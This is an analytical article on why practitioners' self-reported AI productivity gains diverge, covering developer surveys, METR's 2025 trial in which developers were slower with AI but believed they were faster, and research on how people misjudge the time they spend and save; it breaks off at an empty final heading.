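# Why practitioners' self-reports of AI productivity gains diverge so widely

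## What the reports say and how a productivity gain is expressed

A self-report is a person's own estimate, given in a survey, an interview or a blog post, of how much artificial intelligence (AI) changes what they get done at work. The estimate is usually a multiplier, called the uplift, where 1x means that AI makes no difference and 2x means that the person gets twice as much done. Published self-reports range from no gain to 10x or more, even among people with similar jobs who use the same few products. Most of them come from software development. Programmers at first used AI to complete single lines of code, and now they hand whole tasks to coding agents, systems such as Claude Code and Codex that carry out multi-step programming work on their own.

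### The spread

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has polled developers for sixteen years, and its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Atlassian, which sells project management software, asks developers how many hours AI saves them. The 2025 answers appear in Atlassian's *AI adoption is rising, but friction persists* and the 2026 answers in InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed technical workers in early 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has polled its own staff several times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines the highest average from those polls, and a commenter on the post quotes an earlier poll with 16 respondents. The programmers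 Staltz and Collinsworth wrote about their own work in *I am 7x more productive with AI* (2026) and *LLMs and performative productivity* (2026), respectively.

| Source | Who answered, and when | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 14,428 developers and other technologists, 2026 | Attitude to AI tools at work | 62% favourable, 22% unfavourable |
| Atlassian | Developers, 2025 | Hours saved per week | 68% save more than 10 |
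| InfoQ | Developers in Atlassian's next survey, 2026 | Hours saved per week | 26% save 10 or more |
| METR | 349 technical workers, February–April 2026 | Change in speed, and in the value of their work | Median 3x for speed, 1.4x to 2x for value |
| Anthropic | Its engineers and researchers, 2025 | Change in their productivity | 50% more |
| *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* | 16 Anthropic employees using Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Gain from that model | 30% to 700% more, mean 152% |
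| Staltz | One programmer, July 2026 | His lines of code per day against 2017–2023 | 7.63x; his own verdict is 5x to 8x |
| Collinsworth | One programmer, June 2026 | Whether AI had been a net gain for him | Much faster, but doubtful as a gain; no figure |

Stack Overflow's 2026 developer survey is the broadest of these surveys but gives the least information about the size of productivity gains. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that the share of respondents with a favourable view of AI rises to 71% among those who use it every day. According to Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), about 75% of respondents found AI useful or very useful for implementing software, and 35% for communication. Stack Overflow counts 87% of respondents as having at least some trust in AI output, but that figure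 includes the 48% who trust it when they can easily check it. Only 6.6% trust it for important decisions. None of these answers can be converted into a productivity multiplier, because a developer who thinks AI saves ten minutes a day and one who thinks it does the work of five colleagues can both tick "very favorable".

Atlassian did ask about the size of the gain. The share of developers who reported saving ten hours a week or more fell from 68% to 26% in a year, and in 2026 only 28% reported noticeably less friction in their work than before AI. The respondents or the questions may have changed, or people may have started comparing themselves with the previous year instead of a time before AI. These explanations are much more likely than the tools having got worse.

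### Two programmers

Unlike most enthusiasts, Staltz checked his impression against a count. He first guessed that his gain was 6x, then ran a script over his code contributions on GitHub from two periods. From 2017 to 2023 he wrote nearly everything by hand, and for 49 days in June and July 2026 he worked almost entirely through agents. Lines added minus lines deleted averaged 349 per calendar day in the first period and 2,664 in the second, a gain of 7.63x. He defends the measure by arguing that he is comparing one person's output on comparable projects, and that more features require more code.

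His data also support other figures. Lines added per day, without subtracting deletions, rose about 6.0x. Commits, the separate batches in which a programmer saves changes, rose from 4.4 to 9.3 a day (2.1x). The net count also somewhat favors the recent period, because programmers often delete code long after they write it, and the 2026 code was at most seven weeks old. He deleted 43 lines for every 100 he added in the early period and 27 in the recent one. These points don't make 7.63x wrong as a count of net lines, but they do mean that a careful person with good records can get anything from 2x to nearly 8x from the same table.

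Collinsworth had much the same experience but drew the opposite conclusion. He agrees that agents let him do "far more, much faster". He updated old projects, added features, wrote tests and fixed bugs faster than he ever had. Looking back, he found that users gained almost nothing from most of the updates, nobody used the new features, and he had soon abandoned the new projects. He had also contributed to codebases at work without understanding them. He came to call much of this activity "more theatrical than productive", though he still thinks agents can be very useful when used with care.

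The two men disagree more about what to count than about what happened. Staltz's examples of his new productivity include games for his children and a spreadsheet program he had long wanted to build. Collinsworth calls his own side projects "a pile of junk". If Collinsworth had run the same script on his own code, he might well have got a large multiplier too.

### What would have happened without AI

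Any uplift figure compares what happened with AI to what would have happened without it. Suppose a programmer fixes a fault in two hours with an agent. The counterfactual is the time the same programmer would have needed to fix it without the agent. If T₁ is the time with AI and T₀ is the time without it, the uplift on that task is T₀/T₁. Nobody can observe both times, because a programmer who has fixed the fault once already knows how to fix it.

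Most self-reports rely on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. In one survey question, for instance, METR asks respondents to estimate how many months last month's work would have taken them without it. Staltz instead used his own earlier work as the baseline, which is better than guessing. But much besides AI can change between 2017 and 2026, and he concedes that the result depends on which projects he measures and how much "slack or slop" he allows.

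A randomized controlled trial estimates the missing number differently, by comparing groups of tasks. Researchers collect a list of tasks and randomly decide, for each one, whether the worker may use AI. If the tasks are people's ordinary work rather than exercises set by the researchers, the trial is a field experiment. Each task still yields only one of the two times, but over many tasks, random assignment spreads hard and easy tasks, and good and bad days, roughly equally across both groups. The average time in the group without AI can therefore stand in for the unobserved T₀ in the other group, and the ratio of the two averages estimates the uplift.

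A personal impression has no such second group, and collecting more impressions does not create one. If most people misjudge T₀ in the same direction, a survey of ten thousand will give a precise average with the same bias. In METR's 2025 trial, for example, developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been 20% faster, according to Dubach's summary.

Trial results are also uncertain, and researchers express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. If a trial finds an uplift of 1.2x with a 95% interval from 0.9x to 1.6x, its data are compatible with AI making people anywhere from 10% slower to 60% faster. The 95% means that if researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95 in every 100 of the intervals they calculated would contain the true effect. More data narrow the interval, but halving it generally takes four times as many tasks.

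The results of a small survey also depend on who happens to be in it. Among the 16 Anthropic employees, the mean reported gain was 152%, and at least one person answered 700%. Without one such answer, the mean would be about 115%.

The interval accounts only for chance, so an estimate can have a narrow interval and still be distorted by who took part or how time was recorded. When METR repeated its trial with newer tools, more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR (2026) judged that their absence probably lowered the estimated speedup. It also found its time records unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

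### Percentages and multipliers

Some of the spread in the table arises because people express the same change as time saved, speed or extra output, which gives very different numbers. If AI cuts the time for a piece of work by a fraction r, speed rises to 1/(1 − r) times the original. A speed of s times the original means a time saving of 1 − 1/s and, over the same hours, an output increase of s − 1.

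| Statement | Time for the same work | Speed | Output in the same hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| "19% more time" | 119% | 0.84x | 16% less |
| "20% less time" | 80% | 1.25x | 25% more |
| "50% more output" | 67% | 1.5x | 50% more |
| "Half the time" | 50% | 2x | 100% more |
| "3x faster" | 33% | 3x | 200% more |
| "10x" | 10% | 10x | 900% more |

"50% faster" is therefore ambiguous between 1.5x and 2x, depending on whether the speaker means output or time. Large percentages can be misread in another way. The 700% in the Anthropic poll means 8x if it is an increase over the old level, but 7x if it is a share of that level. Hours saved are also ambiguous. A developer who works 40 hours and saves ten may mean that the week's output would once have taken 50 hours, which is 1.25x, or that a former 40-hour workload now takes 30, which is 1.33x. On either reading, the ten-hour savings that most developers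 reported in Atlassian's 2025 survey amount to a modest multiplier, unless the true savings were well over ten hours.

Multipliers also exaggerate differences between large gains, which makes the highest claims the most sensitive to small errors in the time people think they spent. If a job used to take ten hours, someone who now does it in two reports a 5x gain and someone who does it in one reports 10x, although their times differ by only an hour. A programmer who spends two hours on the job but forgets one hour of reading and correcting the agent's code will therefore report 10x instead of 5x. If the job still takes nine hours, forgetting one of them only raises the figure from 1.11x to 1.25x.

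Averaging multipliers across tasks can also overstate the overall gain. If AI makes one hour-long task four times as fast and leaves another unchanged, the mean of the two multipliers is 2.5x. But the two tasks together now take 75 minutes instead of 120, which is a 1.6x speedup.

A multiplier also needs a stated base, meaning the work it applies to, and many reports leave this out or lose it in the retelling. Hamy, in *How Much Faster is Coding with AI Agents?*, went from 7 pull requests (code changes submitted for review) a week to 20. He calls this about 3x on coding and warns that his whole job has not sped up by that much. If coding had filled 30% of his week, to take an illustrative figure, tripling its speed would make the whole week's work 1.25x as fast. Willison (2025), in *No, AI is not Making Engineers 10x as Productive*, likewise applied his estimate of 2x to 5x only to typing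 code, a small part of what he does. *Grounded take on agentic coding*, by iximiuz, gives a headline range of 10x to 100x for work where the developer already knows exactly what to do and how. One complete feature in the same post, an author profile page with its dashboard, took two working days instead of an estimated week or more by hand, a gain of roughly 2.5x. All three writers are careful about the base, but a reader who remembers only "3x", "5x" or "100x" no longer knows what work the figure covers.

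### What goes into a reported number

Even after everyone has agreed on units and base, a reported uplift remains a compound. For one person it can be written as

reported uplift = true uplift × effect of interpretation × error of judgement,

and a published average then depends on which people's answers went into it.

The true uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies what a person gets done, given their work, skill and tools. The effect of interpretation is how much their reported number changes with what they take the question to mean. For example, *How I became a 5x engineer with Claude Code* gives one programmer's gain as about 1.5x in delivery time, but 3x to 5x when code quality is also counted. The error of judgement is the factor by which their estimate differs from the true value of the quantity they have in mind. Selection into the sample determines whose answers enter the average,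 without changing any individual answer. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow's respondents chose to take part and are not a random sample of developers.

In a hypothetical example, a developer whose work has become 1.3x as valuable might misread a question about value as one about speed. If the developer works 2x as fast but overestimates that by a quarter, they will answer 2.5x. A colleague whose work has become 2.5x as valuable, and who understands the question and judges correctly, will also answer 2.5x. A reader can't distinguish the two cases from the answers alone. If colleagues who gain little from AI don't open the questionnaire, the published median may also be 2.5x, even though the typical person in the workforce would have answered 1.5x.

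## The 2025 trial that compared felt speed with clocked speed

To find out how much of a reported gain is misjudgement, researchers have to time the work and ask the people who did it how fast they think they were. METR did both in its 2025 trial of 16 experienced programmers, who took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

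The tools used in the trial are now out of date. Participants mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet inside a code editor, and by February 2026 METR itself thought that developers were probably gaining more from AI than they had a year earlier. The trial still matters because it compared how fast developers worked with how fast they believed they worked, for the same developers on the same tasks.

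### How the trial worked

All 16 developers contributed regularly to large, old open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code and included the machine-learning library scikit-learn and the Haskell compiler GHC. The typical participant had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real work for the project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split long tasks into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random, usually by a simulated coin flip, whether the developer could use AI on that task. Developers could use any AI tool on 136 tasks, or none if they thought it wouldn't help, and had to do the other 110 without generative AI, including AI autocompletion.

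One task was to fix a sentence splitter in stdlib, a JavaScript library, that counted each exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer predicted the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and it took 24 minutes.

METR gave most participants a subscription to Cursor Pro, a code editor with a chat window and an agent that can search files, edit them and run commands. Each developer also had a half-hour introductory call that included basic training. They did most of the work in February and March 2025, when Claude Code had only just appeared as a preview.

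The clocked times came mainly from the developers' own records. For each task, they wrote down the active time they needed to submit a change and any time they spent revising it after another developer's review, but not the days spent waiting for that review. Most also recorded their screens. On the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the developers' own entries and 25% by the length of the videos, so bad timekeeping doesn't explain the result.

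Plain averages would have been misleading, because chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The developers' forecasts of the time without AI averaged 116 minutes in that group and 106 in the other. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the equation

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast without AI, and A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. α and δ describe how forecasts translate into actual times, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. Among tasks with the same forecast, those with AI took e^β times as long as those without. A β of about 0.174 gives 1.19, or 19% more time. The plain averages differ by 34%, so the correction made the slowdown smaller.

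### Forecasts, beliefs and measured times

METR also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The table compares their forecasts with the developers'. The last column divides the measured time by the time each group expected or remembered, so 1 would mean a correct estimate.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Speed | Measured time ÷ estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
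| Economics experts, forecast | 39% less | 1.64x | 1.95 |
| Machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% less | 1.61x | 1.92 |
| Developers, forecast before each task | 24% less | 1.32x | 1.57 |
| Developers, belief afterwards | 20% less | 1.25x | 1.49 |
| Measured | 19% more (95% interval 2% to 39% more) | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) | 1 |

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI. Looking back, the developers believed AI had shortened such a task to 80 minutes, when it had actually lengthened it to 119. The perception gap, which compares the speed change people believed they had with the one researchers timed, is therefore 1.19/0.80, or about 1.5. It would be about 1.3 if the true slowdown were only 2%, the bottom of the interval, and about 1.7 at the top.

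Differences in how developers interpreted the question can explain little of this gap. The exit survey asked how much AI had changed the time needed for the tasks in the experiment, on a scale where 2 meant twice as fast and 0.5 meant half as fast. A developer who cared more about code quality, or about getting to projects they would otherwise have skipped, had no reason to include that in the answer.

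Participants averaged about 30 hours of work in the trial, roughly half of it with AI, but their estimate of the time AI saved only fell from 24% to 20%. They overestimated the saving but were fairly good at judging how tasks compared. Their forecast times correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They also had some sense of where AI would help. Tasks on which they expected it to save at least a third of the time showed no slowdown, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank.

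The experts overestimated by even more, although METR had described the projects and the developers' experience to them and offered up to $50, or $100 in some cases, for an accurate forecast. Most earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers faster, which probably led the experts to expect the same here. Their mistake is a reason not to attribute the developers' error purely to memory, since the experts hadn't done the tasks and had nothing to misremember.

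### Where the time went

Hired labellers recorded what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, to within about ten seconds. The researchers analysed 84 of those hours, after excluding faulty videos and those that disagreed with the time sheets. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They were also idle slightly more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time on AI tasks. Waiting took about 4%, which is far too little to explain the slowdown by itself. The labellers began with the shorter recordings, so the shares may differ for long tasks.

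Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code changes that Cursor generated. Three quarters of them reported reading every line of AI code they used, and 56% often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding all the generated code and writing his own.

The maintainer of jsdom, a project that recreates most of a web browser in JavaScript, contributed 19 tasks and later wrote about them. Two of the tasks he did with AI took much longer than he expected. Finding out why a test suite was slow took 4 hours 7 minutes instead of 30 minutes, and writing a large batch of tests took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of one hour. Together they took up more than a quarter of his 31 recorded hours. He doesn't treat them as proof that AI slowed him down, since both might have taken longer by hand, and he also misjudged tasks he did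 without AI.

In his account of the work in between, the agent didn't follow conventions that were plain from neighbouring files, got stuck on trivial formatting errors, and kept adding a constant that isn't in the relevant web standard. He eventually found a prompt that produced three or four good tests in a row, but then the agent went wrong again and he had to restart it. Trying to get it to do everything became a kind of game, which he found more engaging than typing out near-identical code. When he reread his notes, he saw how much time the false starts had taken, and he was no longer surprised that AI had slowed him down while seeming to speed him up.

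Another participant, Philipp Burckhardt, was less sure about his own case. Fortune quotes him saying he would like to believe his productivity hadn't suffered, but that AI may have "even hampered my efforts".

### Which explanations survived

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and checked each against surveys, interviews, recordings and subsets of the data.

| Verdict | Possible reasons |
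|---|---|
| Likely to contribute | Over-optimism about AI; developers' familiarity with the project; large and complex code; unreliable AI output; unwritten knowledge of the project that the AI lacked |
| Unclear | Overusing AI because of the experiment; unrepresentative tasks; tasks that grew when AI was available; the order of tasks; who agreed to take part; trading speed for ease; weaker first submissions; below-average skill with the tools; slow output; failure to get the best out of the models |
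| Unlikely | An unfamiliar editor; cheating or too little use of AI; unfinished tasks; the choice of time measure; the choice of statistical method; outdated models |

Over-optimism belongs in the first row because developers didn't have to use AI. If they had noticed that it was slowing them down, they could have stopped, and the measured effect should then have been close to zero. The 19% slowdown makes much more sense if they couldn't tell that they were slower, so their misjudgement was probably one of its causes.

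There is also moderate evidence that familiarity with the work contributed to the slowdown. AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they rated themselves experienced in, and on those they could do from memory. On unfamiliar tasks, it could help a lot. One developer who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a change, thought the job would have taken him three more hours without AI.

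The evidence on whether AI made the work easier or made tasks grow is less clear. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, so they presumably found it useful in some way, and some reported that AI made the work less effortful. The developers also wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast time on AI tasks, but that difference could easily be chance, and longer code may not do more. If AI had led people to do more than the task required, those who noticed this happening should have slowed down the most, but they slowed down less than the rest. All of these comparisons split an already small dataset, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single one.

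### Objections to the slowdown

Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, doubts that the trial can support a precise figure. He points out that the interval ends very close to zero and objects to how the researchers calculated it. Their method assumes that tasks don't affect one another, but the developers chose the order of their tasks. Someone may be quicker with a new tool after using it eight times, or sluggish on the fourth task in a row. If the AI tasks tended to come at different points in the sequence from the others, part of the 19% could be due to tiredness or practice.

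Becker and colleagues can't rule this out, although no participant reported scheduling tasks that way. Seven of the jsdom maintainer's first eleven tasks were AI tasks, against two of his last eight. He had mostly been reviewing other people's code in recent years, so if he got quicker as he settled back into writing his own, that would have favored the tasks without AI. One developer's schedule can't show that this happened across the group, and some of the others may have done more of their AI tasks late.

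The estimate holds up when the researchers vary their analysis choices. About 12% of the submitted changes never went through review, so the researchers had to estimate how long revisions would have taken. Even the extreme assumption of an extra hour on every such task in one group and none in the other only moves the slowdown to 14% or 23%, depending on which group gets the extra hour. Excluding every developer who failed to finish an assigned task gives 21%. But the interval widened somewhat when the researchers allowed for chance in which developers took part, as well as in which tasks. Its lower end had been only 2%, so even a small widening could make it include zero. Recht asked METR to release the data so that others could run their own checks, and METR has since published it.

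The most common objection was that participants lacked practice, since 56% had never used Cursor. Willison (2025) suggested that AI-assisted programming has a much steeper learning curve than people expect, and that the trial mainly measured developers who were still learning. Nate Rush, who led the trial with Joel Becker, replied that some earlier studies had found speedups among developers with no more practice, and that over 90% of the participants had already used language models, which most outside reviewers had considered the skill that mattered. He added that long practice with AI might make people worse at working without it, which would increase the measured speedup without making anyone faster than before. He conceded that some skills may develop only over hundreds of hours, and that the trial couldn't detect them.

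The trial's data give the learning-curve theory little support. AI slowed developers who had used Cursor before about as much as those who hadn't, and leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks made no clear difference. The jsdom maintainer, who was new to agents, also thought they were too easy to learn for inexperience to matter much.

The main counterevidence was one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who got faster. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective* identifies him as Quentin Anthony, a PhD student, and gives his speedup as 38%. Anthony attributed little of the speedup to ability, since he rated all the participants as very good. He used AI only for work he knew it could handle and set himself a time limit, because he found it hard to stop when a solution seemed close. According to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower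 even if they feel faster* (2025), he also chose different models for different jobs.

These habits may well have helped him, but the evidence that long practice helps became weaker after the paper came out. A second participant told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. He had been slower with AI, and adding his tasks to the group with over 50 hours of experience reduces its speedup from roughly 25% to roughly zero. With only two people in the group, neither figure is strong evidence of how practice affects speed.

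The projects were unusual, because most programmers don't work on million-line codebases that they have known for five years. Becker and colleagues write that their results are compatible with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. This limits where the slowdown applies but doesn't cast doubt on the measurement.

The choice of tasks could have biased the measurement for these developers too. They submitted the task lists themselves, and one participant later explained that he had left out work that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. He also found it easier to submit neat, well-defined tasks than large open-ended ones, where he thought AI might have helped more. If others did the same, the 19% figure overstates how much AI slowed their work as a whole, and AI might even have sped it up.

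### The slowdown and the misjudgement

METR wanted readers to separate the claim that AI slowed these developers down from the claim that they misjudged its effect. In a note on how it presented the trial, METR says it considered titling its main chart "Developers Overestimate Speedup", because the evidence for the misjudgement was stronger and more likely to hold in other settings. It chose "AI Slows Down Developers" because it trusted the measurement and didn't want to play down a result that conflicted with some of its earlier work on what AI can do.

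The slowdown is a reasonable best estimate for experienced people working on familiar, mature projects with the tools of early 2025, though a small bias from the order of tasks could mean the true effect was zero. Steve Newman, who reviewed the paper before publication, argues in Second Thoughts that both the findings and at least some of the stories of huge productivity gains are real. Both can easily be true if the stories come from new projects or later tools.

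The misjudgement is much harder to explain away. The developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but even the favourable end of the interval is a 2% increase. Recht, who rejects the statistics, still concludes that people are far too optimistic about what the tools do for them. Participants chose their own tasks, but the exit survey asked about those same tasks, so work they held back can't explain the misjudgement.

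The direction of the gap is more certain than its size. Developers made their forecasts one task at a time, but the exit survey asked for a single overall figure, sometimes up to six weeks after their last task. The instructions also called the study the "METR Human Uplift Pilot" and suggested that participants might like to know whether AI really sped them up, which may have nudged some of them towards reporting a gain. The ratio of 1.5 is an average over 16 people who used one generation of tools. Faster tools could shrink it if people's real speed rises while their impressions stay roughly the same. Someone who reports 3x with a 2026 agent may be overestimating by more than these developers did, by less, or not at all, so dividing that figure by 1.5 would be a guess.

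## Why people misjudge the time a tool saves them

To estimate uplift, people have to remember how long a job took with AI and imagine how long it would have taken without it. If the question is about their work in general, they also have to combine many such estimates into one number. Uplift is the ratio of the two times, so errors in them multiply. Suppose a job took 100 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 minutes by hand. Someone who remembers 80 minutes and imagines 120 will report a gain of 1.5x where there was none. Two errors of 20% are therefore enough to produce a gap between perceived and actual uplift as large as the average one in METR's 2025 trial.

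### Remembering how long it took

Screen time is easier to recall-check than most activities because phones and computers log it. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, pooled studies that had both logs and self-reports of digital media use. Across 66 comparisons the two correlated at 0.38, so differences in actual use account for only about a seventh of the variation in self-reports. In 49 comparisons of group averages, three self-reported averages fell within 5% of the logged average, 23 were too high and 23 were too low. Overall, self-reports were 21% above the logs, but the confidence interval ran from 6% below to 54% above, so the pooled data show no clear tendency to over- or underestimate.

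Some of the errors are large. *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* describes an early study by Junco in which 49 students said they spent 145 minutes a day on Facebook, but software on their computers logged 26. The software didn't record phone use, so the true error was probably smaller.

According to Parry and colleagues, memory is least reliable for things that people do often and mix with other activities. Working with an AI assistant fits that description, since a day of it can consist of dozens of short exchanges between reading, testing and meetings. Asking soon afterwards helps. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, the phones of 495 adolescents recorded an average of 1.64 hours of social media use. The adolescents' estimates for the past year averaged 1.44 hours, but those they gave just after the tracking period averaged 1.63.

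People estimate their total working hours more accurately, perhaps because most jobs have a schedule. In *The overestimated workweek revisited*, Robinson, Martin and colleagues (2011) compared recalled hours with time diaries in the United States and Belgium and found that employees overestimate by 5% to 10%. Most of the excess came from people who reported long weeks. Frazis and Stewart (2014) reply in *Is the workweek really overestimated?* that any bias in the main US employment survey is small. In their earlier comparison, people overstated their "usual" hours but were right on average about the hours they had actually worked.

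That difference matters for AI surveys because a question about how many hours AI saves per week is about a usual week. To answer it, people have to average over weeks that may have little in common, and the working-hours research suggests that this averaging can bias their answers even when they remember a particular week accurately. But an error of 5% or 10% is far too small to explain the result of METR's trial.

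### Imagining the work without AI

People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks have overrun. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Lobentanzer (2026) cites it in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* to help explain why AI so often falls short of expectations.

The planning fallacy inflates a reported gain only if people are more optimistic about working with AI than about working without it. If they underestimate both times by the same proportion, the error cancels when they divide one by the other. If they underestimate only the time the job would take without AI, they report too small a gain.

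Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found this pattern for very short tasks. They wrote 24 tasks, such as adding two numbers, finding a spelling error or summarising a short text, and asked 600 people to predict how long the tasks would take. They then randomly assigned another 1,001 people either to work by hand or to use a chatbot running GPT-4o, and recorded their times with a hidden timer.

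People in the first sample expected a task to take 99 seconds by hand and 43 with AI. The actual averages were 94 and 86 seconds, so almost all of their error was in the estimate for AI. They expected AI to save 55.7 seconds, but it saved 7.5, a saving that could easily be due to chance. On the easier half of the tasks, AI made people about ten seconds slower. Writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, longer than the 43 they had expected the whole task to take with AI.

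A general faith in help doesn't fully explain this, because people expected to save only about 11 seconds when Yu and colleagues asked about assistance from another, highly intelligent participant. But the experiment compared one group's forecasts with another group's times, so it can't show what people would have remembered. The tasks were also so short that opening a chat and typing a request could cancel out any benefit.

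For longer work, estimates of the unaided time can also be badly off. In METR's trial, a developer expected a sentence-splitter fix to take an hour by hand, but it took 24 minutes. If the task had been randomly assigned to be done with AI and had taken the predicted 45 minutes, the developer would have thought AI saved 15 minutes when it had nearly doubled the time.

### Random error and bias

These mistakes have different consequences depending on whether people share them. A person's report can be written as

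log(reported gain) = log(true gain) + b + e

where b is an error that everyone makes in the same direction, called bias, and e is the person's own random error, which is positive for some people and negative for others.

Suppose AI makes everybody in a company 1.5x as fast, b is zero, and people are typically off by a factor of 1.5 either way. If the random errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the answers will lie between 1x and 2.25x, and about one in forty will be above 3.4x. The answers will vary widely even though the tool helps everyone equally, and the highest will come from the people with the largest upward errors. This may partly explain why the excess in working hours came mainly from people who reported long weeks.

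Bias moves the whole distribution without widening it. If everyone in the company also overestimates by 30%, the median answer rises from 1.5x to 1.95x. In a large survey, random error hardly affects the median, but it raises the ordinary mean because random errors in multipliers don't cancel. If the true gain is 1.5x, two people who are wrong by a factor of 1.5 in opposite directions will report 2.25x and 1x, which average 1.63x.

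Physicians who use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes, show how weak the link between felt and measured time savings can be. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) compares survey answers from 252 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, with activity logs from their medical records system. In the survey, 86.5% said the scribe had reduced the time they spent on documentation. The logs for the larger group of 310 adopters are consistent with those answers on average, since time on notes fell 22%, from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour.

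The survey answers correctly indicated that documentation time had fallen, but they were a poor guide to which physicians had saved time. In the researchers' model, a physician whose logged time hadn't changed had a 31% chance of saying that the scribe decreased it significantly, compared with only 42% for one whose time had fallen by 20 minutes per scheduled hour. The relationship wasn't statistically significant, although the interval doesn't rule out a moderate one.

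The logs can't show how much of the fall was due to the scribe, because the study had no comparison group and its physicians had chosen to use one. In a randomized trial at UCLA that Lobentanzer describes, one scribe cut time spent on notes by 9.5% relative to usual practice, and another had no clear effect. But the UCLA physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, compared with 59% in San Francisco.

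### Causes specific to AI

None of this explains why people would be more optimistic about AI than about other kinds of help. Several explanations are plausible, but researchers have tested few of them directly.

One reason is that people mistake less effort for less time. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a companion experiment with 1,237 people in which AI lowered felt effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale but made no clear difference to the overall time taken. The paper suggests that the easier work may have led people to overestimate the speedup. A study of medical scribe software fits this idea too. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) followed 79 clinicians in Hawaii for three months. Their ratings of how rushed they felt fell by 58% and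 their ratings of mental demand by 46%, but logs showed that those who used the scribe most spent only 21% less time on notes.

These results show that effort and time don't always change together, but not that people confuse them. To test that, researchers would have to change how hard a task feels while keeping its duration fixed, and then ask how long it took. The last study in *The efficiency-gain illusion* also fits poorly with the idea. Yu and colleagues had 592 people start with two tasks by hand, two tasks with AI, or a personality questionnaire, and then do two easy tasks on which AI was optional. Those who had started with AI were less inclined to agree that working by hand was faster, but their views on which way took more effort hadn't clearly changed. If people believed AI was faster because it felt easier, both views should probably have changed.

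The same study is the best test so far of whether experience corrects the error. Participants were randomly assigned to start with AI or by hand, so using AI must itself have strengthened the belief that it saves time. It also made people more likely to choose AI again. Those who started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who started by hand. The effect may not last beyond a single session, and two tasks are very little practice. But in the companion experiment, frequent AI users were no better at predicting its speed than infrequent users.

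Failing to count time spent waiting for the tool is a weaker explanation, at least for the tools in these studies. Waiting took about 4% of the time on AI tasks in METR's trial, and the chatbot in the companion experiment replied in about three seconds. Coding agents can now work on their own for much longer, so a person could forget much more waiting, but these experiments don't cover that case. Waiting may also waste no time if the person does something else useful meanwhile.

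Vivid successes could inflate people's estimates when they average their time savings across tasks. A programmer might do ten tasks with AI, each taking an hour. If nine would also have taken an hour by hand and the tenth would have taken five, AI cut the total from 14 hours to ten, a gain of 1.4x. If the programmer later remembers only the success and two of the ordinary tasks, the same calculation gives a cut from seven hours to three, a gain of 2.3x. This is plausible because finishing five hours' work in one makes a better story than saving no time. None of the studies here has checked which AI tasks people remember.

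People may also forget the time they spend correcting AI output. In interviews with system administrators, *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) found that people wrote and refined several prompts for one task and spent time verifying the output, but that they or their organisations overlooked this effort when judging productivity. Yet people can recall such work when asked. *The Fast and Spurious* (Afroz and Trinkenreich, 2025) surveyed 415 software practitioners, and the frequent users reported both faster task completion and a heavier burden of reviewing code. So the main problem may be that people don't subtract repair time when they estimate a saving, rather than that they forget it. Comparing remembered repair time with recorded repair time would show which is the case.

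The system administrators also said that once they were used to AI, doing a task by hand felt frustratingly slow. That could lead people to overestimate how long their old way of working took, and so overstate the gain. They could also understate the gain if they come to see AI speed as normal and stop counting it. We can't tell from interviews which effect is larger.

Finally, people may answer from what they already believe about AI and barely draw on their experience. The strongest evidence for this is an experiment in which half the participants had never used the tool.

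### Felt and measured gains in the same study

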